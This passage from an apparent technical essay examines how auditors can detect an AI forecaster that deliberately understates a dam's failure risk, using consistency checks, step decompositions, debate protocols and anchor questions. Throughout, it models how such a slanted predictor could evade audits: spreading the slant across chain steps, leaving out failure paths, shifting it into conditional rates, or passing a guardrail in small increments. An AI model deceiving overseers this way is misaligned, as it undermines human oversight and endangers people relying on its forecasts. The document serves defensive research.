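| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did much better on the three simpler checks but only slightly better on Bayes' rule. Repeating identical questions showed that randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations.

These results did not show whether inconsistency is related to accuracy. Paleka and colleagues tested this with questions whose outcomes were known, 242 from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that they generated from news articles. All had resolved by late August 2024 and concerned events after the models' training data ended. The researchers used GPT-4o to combine the questions into related sets, another model call to discard sets without the intended logical structure, and a relevance score to discard combinations of unrelated events.

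The forecasters were 15 set-ups of 2024 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and o1-preview, some prompted to reason before answering. Most answered 5,000 sets of questions, 500 for each of ten checks. Even o1-mini, then among the best reasoning models, exceeded the tolerance on 58% of the negation pairs built from the market questions.

For each check, the study correlated the forecasters' average violations with their Brier scores. Lower is better for both, so a correlation near 1 means the less consistent forecasters were also less accurate. The table gives the results for the arbitrage metric and shows which checks a useless predictor would pass by answering 0.5 to every question.

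| Check | What must hold | Always 0.5 passes? | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Q(A) + Q(not-A) = 1 | Yes | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Q(A) = Q(A′) | Yes | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | Q(A) ≤ Q(C) if A implies C | Yes | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And/or | Q(A) + Q(C) = Q(A and C) + Q(A or C) | Yes | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | Q(A and C) within the limits set by Q(A) and Q(C) | Yes | 0.68 | 0.54 |
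| Or | Q(A or C) within the limits set by Q(A) and Q(C) | Yes | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | Q(A or C) = Q(A) + Q(C and not-A) | No | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | Q(A) · Q(C given A) = Q(A and C) | No | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chained conditional | The same with three events | No | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | Q(A) is the weighted average over C and not-C | Yes | 0.20 | −0.11 |

The correlation exceeds 0.9 only for the conditional check on market questions. Only the two conditional checks have correlations above 0.7 on both sets of questions. The correlation for negation is positive on one set and negative on the other. On the news questions, the three highest correlations belong to the three checks that a forecaster would fail by always answering 0.5.

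Some checks may also provide little information because errors cancel in them. In *Surprisingly Rational*, Costello and Watts (2012) argued that people reason according to probability theory but with random noise, which cancels in some combinations of judgments and produces familiar biases in others. Suppose noise moves each of an honest predictor's answers about the dam a tenth of the way towards 0.5, on average. The probability of failure becomes 0.23 and that of holding becomes 0.77, which still add up to 1. The two sides of the and/or identity also remain equal, at 0.424. But the product rule is violated, because 0.23 × 0.59 = 0.136 while the joint probability becomes 0.158. This doesn't explain every row, since expected evidence should also show the effect but had low correlations here.

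The exact figures deserve little weight. The study excluded forecasters that did worse than always answering 0.5, which leaves at most 14, several of them built on the same model. Even with 14 independent forecasters, a measured correlation of 0.60 would fit a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.86. The figures also depend on the metric. The correlation for expected evidence on market questions rises from 0.20 to 0.77 with a second metric, which measures how many standard deviations an answer is from consistency.

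### Making a forecaster consistent

If inconsistent forecasters are less accurate, making one consistent might make it more accurate. Fluri and colleagues had already tried something similar by prompting GPT-4 to write down the opposite question first and answer both together. Its strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and its violations of Bayes' rule did not change significantly.

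Paleka and colleagues built a more systematic version, ArbitrageForecaster. It generates questions related to the original, asks an ordinary forecaster all of them, and returns the original question's price after the imaginary trader has finished trading. For a pair of complements, this price is the log-odds average of the two probabilities that the answers imply for the event. If a predictor answers 0.02 for the dam failing and 0.80 for it holding, the implied probabilities of failure are 0.02 and 0.20, and the patched forecast is 0.067. That is still far too low, but high enough for the guardrail to block the plan. If the predictor slants both answers coherently, giving 0.02 and 0.98, the patched forecast is still 0.02.

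The patch can also be applied to its own output, and this was tested for up to four rounds with GPT-4o-mini. On the news questions, four rounds of patching for negation cut the average negation violation from 0.036 to 0.004. But violations of the conditional check more than doubled, from 0.062 to 0.131, and the Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.201.

Other patches did better. Four rounds of patching on paraphrases improved the Brier score to 0.175. Four rounds on expected evidence, each using a new related question, improved the score to 0.173 and nearly halved the average violation over all ten checks. Paleka and colleagues concluded that patching reliably improved the checks it targeted, but did not reliably improve the other checks or accuracy. They also warned that a model trained for consistency could learn to score well on consistency without forecasting better.

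In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) generated related questions for each of a set of GPT-5.1 forecasts. Moving the answers to the nearest consistent set removed every consistency violation they measured but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. Asking a language model to reconcile the answers, without training it to do so, made the score 4.0% worse.

They then trained a small model on past questions with known outcomes and gave it the reasoning behind each related forecast. The model improved the Brier score by 9.3% and cut the different kinds of inconsistency by 82% to 90%. Without the reasoning, the gain in accuracy fell to 2.7%. Most of that gain therefore depended on the evidence behind the forecasts, which the identities don't supply.

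### Errors that checks can and can't see

For a predictor that merely errs, there is a good reason to expect consistency and accuracy to go together. Suppose its answers to two wordings of a question are p + s + e₁ and p + s + e₂. Here p is the honest probability, s is an error common to both answers, and e₁ and e₂ are independent errors that average zero and have variance σ². On average,

squared gap between the answers = 2σ²

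extra Brier penalty for each answer = s² + σ².

If s is zero, the squared gap is twice the penalty. Forecasters with noisier answers will then be both less consistent and less accurate, so an auditor can rank them without waiting for outcomes. Studies of people also link consistency to accuracy. In *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022) compared novices, occasional players and experts on poker probabilities and found that more coherent groups and individuals were also more accurate. A model in which people approximate probabilities from samples accounts for this, because someone who relies on a small sample will tend to give judgments that are both inaccurate and inconsistent.

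General ability can also make consistency correlate with accuracy. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Their forecasters' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, also correlated with the Brier score, at 0.38 on the news questions and 0.55 on the market questions.

A coherent slant is a form of the shared error s, which appears in the penalty but not in the gap. Consistency will therefore track accuracy well if forecasters differ mainly in their noise, as the 2024 models may have done, but not at all if they differ mainly in s. The measured correlation reflects the errors those models made, and it could disappear for a predictor with a different kind.

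The correlation also compares whole forecasters, so it is weak evidence about any single answer. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) compared individual answers within each of seven current models and found that the further an answer was from the one rebuilt from its parts, the further it tended to be from the truth. This is partly arithmetic, because two answers can't be far apart unless at least one is far from the truth. But both can be wrong by the same amount, so a small gap doesn't show that either is right.

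Fluri and colleagues suggested that consistency tests might detect lies, assuming that it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. That is plausible for a predictor that invents each false answer separately, but much less so for one that draws all its answers from a single slanted distribution.

An auditor who chose between predictors on consistency would prefer the slanted one to an honest one whose answers about the dam vary around 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The honest predictor's two answers will typically differ by several percentage points, while the slanted predictor gives 0.02 both times. But the honest predictor's noise adds 0.0025 to its expected Brier score, and the slanted predictor's error adds 0.0324, about 13 times as much.

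## Breaking the forecast into steps

An engineer who has to judge a dam would rarely start with a single number. The usual method is to trace how the dam could fail and judge each stage separately. One route to failure is internal erosion, in which leaking water carries soil out from under the dam. Five things have to happen:

1. Water starts leaking through the foundation.
2. The leak begins to carry soil away.
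3. The lost soil leaves an open channel under the dam.
4. The operator's crews fail to seal the channel.
5. The channel widens until the dam collapses.

Suppose that, with the reservoir raised, this is the only way the dam can fail within ten years. The probability of failure is then the product of five probabilities, each conditional on all the earlier steps:

P(H) = P(E₁) · P(E₂ given E₁) · … · P(E₅ given E₁ to E₄).

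If the five steps have equal conditional probabilities, each is about 0.725, because 0.725⁵ ≈ 0.20. The conditioning matters because steps can share a cause. Two drains that each have a 10% chance of clogging will both clog 1% of the time if they are unrelated, but closer to 10% of the time if the same silt blocks both.

Nobody has records of this dam with a higher reservoir, but there may be records of how often leaks under similar dams carried soil away, or how often crews sealed a channel in time. The probability of each step is also less extreme than the probability of failure. If failure takes five steps with a probability of 0.1 each, its probability is 0.00001. A hundred past cases are enough to test the 0.1 but far too few to test the 0.00001.

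The auditor multiplies the predictor's answers for the five steps and compares the product with the predictor's direct answer. The difference between the two, in log-odds, is the residual. If a predictor answers 0.02 directly but its honest answers for the steps multiply to 0.20, the residual is 2.51. To bring the residual to zero without changing its direct answer, the predictor must slant its answers for the steps too.

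### How slant spreads along a chain

The table shows how far each step must move if a predictor spreads the slant evenly. The last column gives the number of recorded cases an auditor would need to test one step, calculated with the same normal approximation and error rates as for the seepage alarm. The approximation is rough where the counts are small.

| Steps | Honest answer | Slanted answer | Shift in percentage points | Shift in log-odds | Cases needed |
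|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.020 | 18.0 | 2.51 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.725 | 0.457 | 26.7 | 1.14 | 20 |
| 10 | 0.851 | 0.676 | 17.5 | 1.01 | 37 |
| 100 | 0.984 | 0.962 | 2.2 | 0.90 | 350 |

With a hundred steps, the slant almost disappears in percentage terms. Few people would object to 96% where 98% is right. But the shift per step in log-odds levels off at about 0.89.

To see why, write L for −ln P(H), which is ln 5 for the honest forecast and ln 50 for the slanted one. Each of n equal steps has probability e^(−L/n), so its odds are 1/(e^(L/n) − 1). The slant therefore divides the odds of each step by

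(e^(ln 50/n) − 1) / (e^(ln 5/n) − 1).

When x is small, e^x − 1 is almost equal to x, so this ratio approaches ln 50/ln 5 ≈ 2.43 as n grows. The shift in log-odds approaches ln(ln 50/ln 5) ≈ 0.89 from above, because e^x − 1 grows faster than x. In a long chain, the slanted predictor has to overstate the chance that the chain breaks off at each step by a factor of about 2.43, however small that chance is.

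Even if the steps are unequal, any chain that turns 0.20 into 0.02 has at least one step whose log odds are off by 0.89 or more. Dividing a step's odds by k multiplies −ln of its probability by at most k. These logarithms sum to ln 5 across the chain for honest answers and ln 50 for slanted ones, so k must be at least 2.43 for some step, and ln 2.43 is about 0.89.

Errors with no common direction partly cancel. If each answer in a ten-step chain has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3 in log-odds, the rebuilt forecast will typically fall between 0.17 and 0.23. If all ten answers are instead 0.3 too low, the rebuilt forecast is 0.12.

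Long chains also need very precise answers. A hundred answers of 0.98 multiply to 0.13, and a hundred answers of 0.99 multiply to 0.37. A predictor that rounds to whole percentages therefore cannot express its honest estimate of 0.20 as a hundred equal steps.

A simple error about H would slant the later steps more than the earlier ones. A predictor that follows Jeffrey's rule would answer 0.66, 0.63, 0.58, 0.47 and 0.18 for the five steps, instead of 0.725 each time. The slant grows because the earlier steps are evidence of failure, and this predictor's odds of failure stay 12.25 times too low after any evidence. The last step therefore has the full log-odds shift of 2.51, however many steps come before it.

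This makes the last step the best place to look for the slant. An engineer might accept a 66% chance of a leak, but would probably question an 18% chance of collapse once a channel has opened and the crews have failed to seal it. A predictor could hide the slant better by spreading it evenly across the steps, but that would distort the forecast more (a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.285 instead of 0.153). A predictor that is too optimistic about every step would also spread the slant, without trying to hide anything.

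### Plausible steps and a harmful conclusion

In LawZero's design, a second trained component, the Explainer, can propose intermediate statements for a question. The predictor assigns probabilities to those statements, and the system averages over several sets of them to get its answer. Bengio and colleagues argue that this discourages falsely reassuring answers because the stated steps feed into the conclusion and training penalizes errors in them. A chain therefore "cannot be plausible at each step and yet harmful in its conclusion for free."

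The arithmetic supports the words "for free". Their paper does not fix a formula for the penalty, but the logarithmic score gives an idea of its size. The expected penalty for slanted answers is 0.147 per step in the five-step chain and 0.0087 per step in the hundred-step chain. The totals are 0.73 and 0.87, compared with 0.30 for slanting only the direct answer, so splitting the lie into smaller pieces doesn't reduce the total penalty.

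But the penalty is small, because training again averages it over all the training questions, and a question left out of training adds nothing. The penalty also does little to help a human who reads the explanation, since 96% looks as reasonable as 98%. A chain can therefore look plausible at every step and still support a harmful conclusion, unless someone measures the steps closely.

Bengio and colleagues accept that something in the predictor's weights could produce generally coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. They reply that it would have to reveal its goals in the explanations or keep up a coordinated pattern of errors, which they expect to be rare. This reply is stronger against a scheme that needs thousands of false answers than against one that targets a single dam and needs only five.

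Small shifts can also accumulate across decisions. Suppose a guardrail blocks any action that raises the log-odds of failure by 0.30 or more, and an AI system raises the reservoir in ten stages that each add 0.25. Every stage passes, but together they raise the risk from 2% to 20%. Bengio and colleagues recognise that the risk from many acceptable releases could add up this way. They treat safety over the whole sequence as a separate condition and suggest dividing a fixed risk budget among the decisions.

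### A flaw that nobody can find

Researchers have encountered a harder version of this problem in AI debate, where two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge. The systems split a disputed claim into smaller claims, pick one, and repeat this until they reach a claim the judge can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument short enough for an AI may be impossibly long when written in steps a person can judge, so the debate should explore only a small part of it.

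In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate with human debaters and judges on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a published number that is the product of two unknown primes. An honest debater can show that it isn't prime by running a standard test, which doesn't find the factors. The dishonest debater claims there is no prime factor below some number X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but anyone who could reliably tell which is false could also factor the number.

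In a second example, suppose F is false and A is an unrelated statement with a 50% chance of being true. The dishonest debater defends F with two claims, "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of them is false. The debater can split each claim again in the same way, which gives four claims, still with only one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and each has a 99.9% chance of being true. A judge who checks one will almost certainly find nothing wrong, even though F is false.

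Asking for conditional probabilities exposes part of the trick. If the first 1,023 claims are all true, the last must be false, so its conditional probability is zero. Barnes and Christiano had added a rule of this kind to their debates. This lets an honest debater give consistent answers, but assigning zero requires already knowing that F is false, which is the point in dispute.

The same tactic works against a true argument. In the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano laid out for comparison, the largest disagreement on any final claim was between about 100% and 96%, and judges would often have needed to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater. A slanted predictor can undermine a true warning about the dam in the same way, by lowering the probability of each of a hundred steps from 98.4% to 96.2%.

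The slanted predictor could also argue directly that the dam is safe. It could divide the foundation into a hundred stretches and estimate the chance that each one fails if the stretches before it hold. An honest predictor would give each stretch a 0.22% chance of failing, and the slanted one would give it 0.02%. These estimates differ by only 0.2 percentage points, but by 2.40 in log-odds, which is nearly the full slant. The auditor may agree that there is probably a weak stretch but not know where to dig.

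Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust such an argument only if it is short enough to search for a flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws would not overturn it.

### Paying for the size of the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that nobody has to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, assigns each a probability. The prover then picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.

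The prover names the direction of the estimator's error. It gains in proportion to the error if it is right, and loses if it is wrong. In every round but the last, the rules measure the error by comparing the estimator's earlier probability for a claim with the answer implied by its probabilities for the subclaims, much as a residual does. In the last round, they compare the estimator's probability with human judgment.

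Suppose a dishonest prover offers q subclaims, one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator knows which. The estimator gives each a 1/q chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true one, on which the estimator is off by only 1/q. If the prover does this again in the next round, the error shrinks to 1/q². The prover therefore gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw neither side can find.

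Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any prover there is an estimator that limits the prover's average gains from false answers in this way. The estimator needs only moderately more computation than the prover if each round has few subclaims. The bound on the estimator's size contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and a billion for ten. The proof shows that such an estimator exists, but training would still have to find it.

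An honest prover needs two further conditions. It must be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and its argument must be stable. Stability means that if each answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, for some modest number ρ. For example, if two-thirds of studies show that a drug works, the claim that a majority do has ρ = 4, however many studies there are. (A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the original definition of stability, which had affected the main theorem.)

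The path to failure does badly on this test because every step must happen, so one wrong answer breaks the chain. If five steps are each wrong with probability ε and their errors never coincide, the chain breaks with probability 5ε. A pure chain of q steps therefore has ρ = q. The honest prover's guaranteed payoff shrinks by a factor of ρ with each further round, so for a pure chain the new rules guarantee little more than choosing subclaims at random would.

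The protocol rejects true arguments that are unstable, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe as erring on the side of safety. For the dam, whether rejection is safe depends on which claim the prover must show. If the claim is that the evidence supports at most a 5% chance of failure, rejecting the argument leaves the plan blocked, but if it is that the risk is above 5%, the protocol may reject a correct warning. An auditor should therefore put the burden of proof on the claim that the dam is safe.

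The guarantee also holds only on average. Rewards push the debaters towards correct answers over many questions, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not prove that a judge can tell who is right on every question. A prover that is dishonest about a single dam loses very little average reward.

### What splitting does to human forecasts

Comparing a direct answer with a rebuilt one doesn't show which is better. Decision analysts long assumed the rebuilt answer was better, and Burns and Pearl (1980) tested this in *On the Value of Synthetic Judgments*. They had 107 undergraduates answer yes-or-no questions about themselves, such as whether they and their mothers had blue eyes. Then 58 graduate students, paid for accuracy, estimated the proportion who gave each answer, including conditional proportions such as the share with blue eyes among those whose mothers had them.

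Burns and Pearl used Bayes' theorem to rebuild each conditional estimate from a student's estimates in the opposite direction. The rebuilt estimates were about as accurate as the direct ones. The difference was statistically significant in nine comparisons, and the rebuilt estimate was better in five of them.

Burns and Pearl summarise earlier work that found clearer benefits from splitting a question when people knew little about the subject. In a 1975 study by Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon, people estimated quantities such as the pounds of tobacco processed in the United States in 1972, and splitting the question helped most when they had almost no idea of the answer. In a 1973 study by Gettys, Michel and Steiger, direct judgments about familiar traits of students were almost as good as calculated ones, and calculation was clearly better only in an artificial problem about drawing from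 urns. A predictor that knows a lot about dams as a whole may therefore give a better answer directly than by combining estimates for each step.

Splitting a forecast into steps can also introduce errors. In 65% of Burns and Pearl's cases, the true proportion was closer to 0 or 1 than the average estimate was. A similar pull towards the middle causes large errors in a long chain. The honest predictor whose answers all move a tenth of the way towards 0.5 still gives 0.23 when asked directly about the dam, but its rebuilt answer falls to 0.17 with five steps, 0.13 with ten and 0.0013 with a hundred. With a hundred steps, the honest predictor would look far more inconsistent than the dishonest one that misstates only its direct answer.

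Listing alternative causes tends to have the opposite effect. Support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler introduced in 1994, explains this by assuming that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has a level of support, s, and people judge the probability of A, as opposed to B, to be s(A)/(s(A) + s(B)). Spelling out what A includes usually increases its support, because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or makes the possibilities more vivid.

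Suppose "the dam fails" has support 1 and "the dam holds" has support 4, which gives a probability of failure of 0.20. If someone instead lists erosion, flooding and earthquakes as causes, with supports of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the total support for failure becomes 1.5 and the probability rises to 0.27. The residual is 0.41, even though nobody was dishonest. Someone could deliberately lower the rebuilt probability by asking about a long chain of steps, or raise it by asking for a long list of causes.

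### Who chooses the steps

Engineers often use fault trees, diagrams that branch from a system failure to its possible causes. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment, published by the same researchers in 1978, on what happens when branches are missing. College students saw a tree of reasons why a car might not start and estimated how often each was responsible. One group saw six named causes and a category for all other problems. Another group saw the same tree with three of the named causes removed, including ignition faults.

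Students who saw the full tree gave 7.8% to "all other problems". Students who saw the shorter one should have given that category 46.8%, since it now included the missing causes. They gave it only about twice the original figure, which added about a fifth of the missing causes' probability. Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience did almost as badly. In a second study, people who saw shortened trees also judged a car less likely to fail to start.

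Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the effect. People may not think of causes they can't see, may be unsure what each category covers, or may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important. The main reason was that missing causes did not come to mind, and unclear categories added to the effect. An AI predictor may recall more causes than a mechanic, but unclear categories could mislead it too.

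Expert engineers can't be relied on to fix a poor list. Slovic and colleagues cite the 1976 collapse of the Teton Dam, which a congressional committee blamed on engineers who were certain they had solved the serious problems found during construction. About 1 in 300 new dams failed when first filled, yet engineers typically did not calculate a probability of failure. They also cite a study in which seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each engineer gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the ranges contained it.

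An audit that leaves out a path to failure can fail an honest predictor and pass a slanted one. Suppose the dam has a 0.20 chance of failure, with 0.02 from erosion and 0.18 from a flood over the top, and the auditor asks only about the five erosion steps. An honest predictor's answers to those steps multiply to 0.02, but its direct answer is 0.20, so it fails with a residual of 2.51. The slanted predictor also answers the five steps honestly but gives 0.02 as its direct answer, so it passes with a residual of zero.

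The predictor's Explainer could achieve the same effect by leaving out the flood, without saying anything false. Letting the auditor choose the steps prevents this, but the auditor may not think of the flood either. Engineers and other AI systems could draw up separate lists of steps, which helps if they don't all overlook the same things.

Even when the list is incomplete, it also helps to ask, "If the dam fails, what is the chance that internal erosion will be the cause?" The honest answer is 0.10. Dividing the rebuilt 0.02 by 0.10 gives 0.20, the correct probability of failure, even though nobody has mentioned a flood. To keep its answer at 0.02, the slanted predictor would have to say erosion is certain to be the cause, and records of why similar dams failed could contradict that.

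## Questions with known answers and the range they leave

An anchor is a surrounding question whose correct answer people can check without trusting the predictor. For example, an auditor can check an answer about past dam failures against the records. Comparing a predictor's answers with each other can't expose a slant that is consistent across all of them, but anchors add facts that don't come from the predictor. Once anchors fix a few probabilities, the laws of probability limit the others, including the chance that the dam will fail.

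### The fundamental theorem of probability

In 1854 the mathematician George Boole saw the aim of probability theory as finding the probability of one event from the probabilities of connected events. Walley, Pelessoni and Vicig explain in *Direct Algorithms for Checking Coherence and Making Inferences from Conditional Probability Assessments* that he recognised the answer is usually a range. He also suggested algebraic methods for finding the two ends of that range.

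De Finetti called his solution the fundamental theorem of probability. Mundici (2021), in *De Finetti for Mathematics Undergraduates*, gives a short proof. If a forecaster fixes the probabilities of some events, the values they can coherently give to any other event form a closed interval, which is empty only if the fixed probabilities are incoherent. These values have no gaps because a weighted average of two distributions that fit the fixed probabilities also fits them. Gradually changing the weights moves the other event's probability through every value between those the two distributions give it.

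In 1965 the logician Theodore Hailperin showed how to find the ends of the interval by linear programming, a standard method for making a sum as large or as small as possible under constraints that are also sums. The unknowns are the probabilities of every combination of events. The dam and its alarm have four:

- x₁: the dam fails and the alarm goes off
- x₂: the dam fails and the alarm stays silent
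- x₃: the dam holds and the alarm goes off
- x₄: the dam holds and the alarm stays silent.

None of the probabilities can be negative, and they add up to 1. An anchor of 0.16 for the alarm means that x₁ + x₃ = 0.16. One linear program finds the smallest possible value of x₁ + x₂, the probability of failure, and another finds the largest.

Hailperin later added conditional probabilities. If 5% of sound dams (those that will hold for ten years) have an alarm, then x₃ = 0.05(x₃ + x₄). *The fundamental theorem of prevision* (Lad, Dickey and Rahman, 1990) extended the theorem to allow ranges as inputs, including ranges for conditional probabilities. An auditor who knows only that 50% to 70% of failing dams have an alarm before they fail can write 0.5(x₁ + x₂) ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.7(x₁ + x₂).

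The table shows how the interval for the dam shrinks as the auditor adds these anchors one at a time.

| Anchors | Lowest P(H) | Highest P(H) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall alarm rate of 0.16 | 0 | 1 |
| Also an alarm rate of 0.05 among sound dams | 0.116 | 1 |
| Also an alarm rate of 0.5 to 0.7 before failures | 0.169 | 0.244 |

The overall alarm rate of 16% does not narrow the failure probability by itself, because a dam certain to hold and a dam certain to fail could both have that rate. Adding the alarm rate among sound dams rules out the slanted answer of 0.02. Sound dams produce alarms only 5% of the time, so the remaining alarms must come from dams that will fail. Even if every failing dam set off its alarm, an overall rate of 16% would require a failure probability of 0.11/0.95 = 0.116.

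With only two events, a formula does the work of the linear programs:

P(H) = (P(B) − P(B given not-H)) / (P(B given H) − P(B given not-H)).

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the share of people who test positive, once they know how often the test is wrong. If the auditor knew that the alarm rate before failures was exactly 0.60, the interval would shrink to the single value 0.20.

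An empty interval is useful too. If the overall alarm rate were 0.04, no probability of failure would fit, because sound dams alone would produce more alarms than that. Before asking the predictor anything, the auditor would know that at least one anchor was wrong.

Rough answers to related questions can also narrow the range. In an example from Walley and colleagues, a forecaster assigns probabilities to all 27 combinations of results in a three-team football tournament. These put one team's chance of winning the tournament between 0.325 and 0.53, because five combinations leave the winner open. The forecaster then adds loose ranges for the team's chances in those five cases, including an uninformative 0 to 1. This narrows the interval to between 0.396 and 0.495, about half its original width.

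Walley and colleagues also warn about conditions that might have probability zero. The equation for sound dams constrains nothing if the dam is certain to fail, which is why the second interval in the table reaches 1. This causes no problem here, but if the auditor wants bounds on a conditional probability and the anchors allow its condition to have probability zero, the usual linear programs can give wrong answers.

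### When the list of events grows

With n events there can be 2ⁿ combinations. Ten events can have 1,024, and fifty can have more than a million billion. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) traces the history of probabilistic satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a set of probabilities is coherent. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou showed in 1988 that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly in every case.

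An auditor whose anchors all come from the same data may already know that they are coherent, but finding the interval they leave for the high-stakes probability can still be hard. Kaski, Mannila and Mohapatra (2026), in *Optimal Union Probability Interval Is NP-Hard*, proved that finding the interval is NP-hard for the probability that at least one of several events happens, even when the known probabilities concern only single events and pairs.

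These results describe the worst case. An audit with a dozen events has 4,096 combinations, which a laptop can handle. *Probability bounds of logical expressions* documents a function in the R programming language that computes such intervals. For larger audits, *A Brief Tour of Logic and Optimization* (2019) points to column generation, which adds combinations to the calculation only as needed. An auditor can also leave out some anchors. This may make the interval wider than necessary, but it will still contain every value the full set allows.

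### Moving the slant into a conditional

Once the auditor has anchored the overall alarm rate at 0.16, a predictor that answers 0.02 for the dam can no longer lower its alarm forecast to 0.061 to stay coherent, but it can try changing one of the conditional rates instead. The table compares the options.

| What the predictor misstates | Overall alarm rate | Alarm rate before failures | Alarm rate among sound dams |
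|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rate | 0.061 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Rate among sound dams | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.151 |
| Rate before failures | 0.16 | 5.55 | 0.05 |

The last row is impossible because no probability can exceed 1, so the predictor has to put the alarm rate among sound dams at 15.1%. Raising the rate among failing dams to 100% would only lower this to 14.3%.

About 60 records of sound dams would be enough to refute the claim. They would contain three alarms on average at the honest rate of 5%, and about nine at the claimed rate of 15.1%. An auditor who rejects the claim when there are four alarms or fewer would catch the false claim 82% of the time and wrongly reject a true one 4% of the time.

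The predictor could answer that 5% is right for most dams but that this dam has an unusually sensitive alarm. Records from other dams can't settle that, but this dam's own history might. If the alarm has been running for 40 years, the first 30 years contain 60 half-year periods, each followed by at least ten years in which the dam held. These periods aren't fully independent, and the reservoir was lower then. Even so, if the alarm sounded in three of the 60 periods, it would be hard to believe that it is oversensitive, and the predictor would need to explain why higher water triples the alarm rate at a dam that is going to hold.

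### Where anchors come from

Even with good records of failures, the auditor needs the anchors. Counting past failures isn't enough, because few dams have had their reservoirs raised in the same way, and those raised recently haven't yet had ten years to fail. But they have been observed for six months, which is long enough to measure how often alarms go off in that period. The auditor can therefore take the overall alarm rate from recently raised dams and the two conditional rates from older dams whose fate is known. This assumes that the conditional rates are the same for both groups. If higher water sets off alarms at dams in no danger, the interval will be too high.

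Each rate needs its own source:

- Resolved questions give the overall rate, such as how many recently raised dams had an alarm within six months.
- Archives give the rate among sound dams, because most dams hold.
- Measurements at the dam itself show whether its alarm behaves like the others.
- Simulations, or small test dams that engineers break on purpose, help with the rate before failures, since few real dams have failed with a working alarm in place.

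Simulations depend on their builders' assumptions, which is a good reason to enter their results as a range. The auditor should also decide which dams count as comparable, because the predictor could reintroduce the slant by choosing the records.

Questions with known answers are an established way to test human experts. *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* describes a method in which experts estimate both unknown quantities and quantities from their field whose true values are known. Colson and Cooke, in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, reviewed 33 professional studies that used this method. In 32 of them, giving more weight to the experts who did better on the known questions beat weighting everyone equally. But this comparison used the same known questions that had set the weights. The true values of the target quantities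 are rarely available for an independent test, and performance fell when Colson and Cooke set weights on some known questions and tested them on others. Dam engineers have also used expert elicitation, as in Brown and Aspinall's *Use of expert opinion elicitation to quantify the internal erosion process* (2004), which applied it to quantities that are hard to measure.

That method treats known answers as a track record, so it relies on experts being about as good on the unknown questions as on the known ones. A predictor that is dishonest about only one dam would have an excellent track record. The auditor calculates the interval for the dam from outside data, without using the predictor's record or its answers to the anchor questions. Recognising an anchor as a test therefore doesn't help the predictor here, though it could matter if the auditor used the answers to judge the predictor's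 general honesty.

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit that studies how to forecast, collected forecasts on 172 questions from 169 experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of prediction). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* analyses the 38 questions that have resolved so far. Participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with how much risk they saw by 2100, so the short-run results give little help in deciding whose long-run forecast to trust.

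### How much error to allow

Anchors come from finite data, so each needs a tolerance. Suppose the overall alarm rate could be off by 0.03 and the rate among sound dams by 0.02. The probability of failure is lowest when the overall alarm rate is at its minimum and the rates among sound dams and before failures are at their maximums, which gives (0.13 − 0.07)/(0.70 − 0.07) = 0.095. The opposite extremes give (0.19 − 0.03)/(0.50 − 0.03) = 0.340. This interval is more than three times as wide as before.

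A slanted predictor could give any answer in this range. It could answer 0.095, less than half the honest probability, and still be consistent with the anchors. It could answer 0.02 only if the auditor allowed an error of almost 0.08 in the overall alarm rate, which would mean accepting a rate only half the measured one.

To meet these tolerances with 95% confidence, the auditor would need about 570 recently raised dams to measure the overall rate to within 0.03, about 460 sound dams to measure their rate to within 0.02, and about 90 failed dams to measure the rate before failures to within 0.10. Each range would still have a 5% chance of missing the true rate. By a rule that also goes back to Boole, the chance that at least one of the three misses could be as high as 15%. Lowering that maximum to 5% would take about 50% more records for each anchor.

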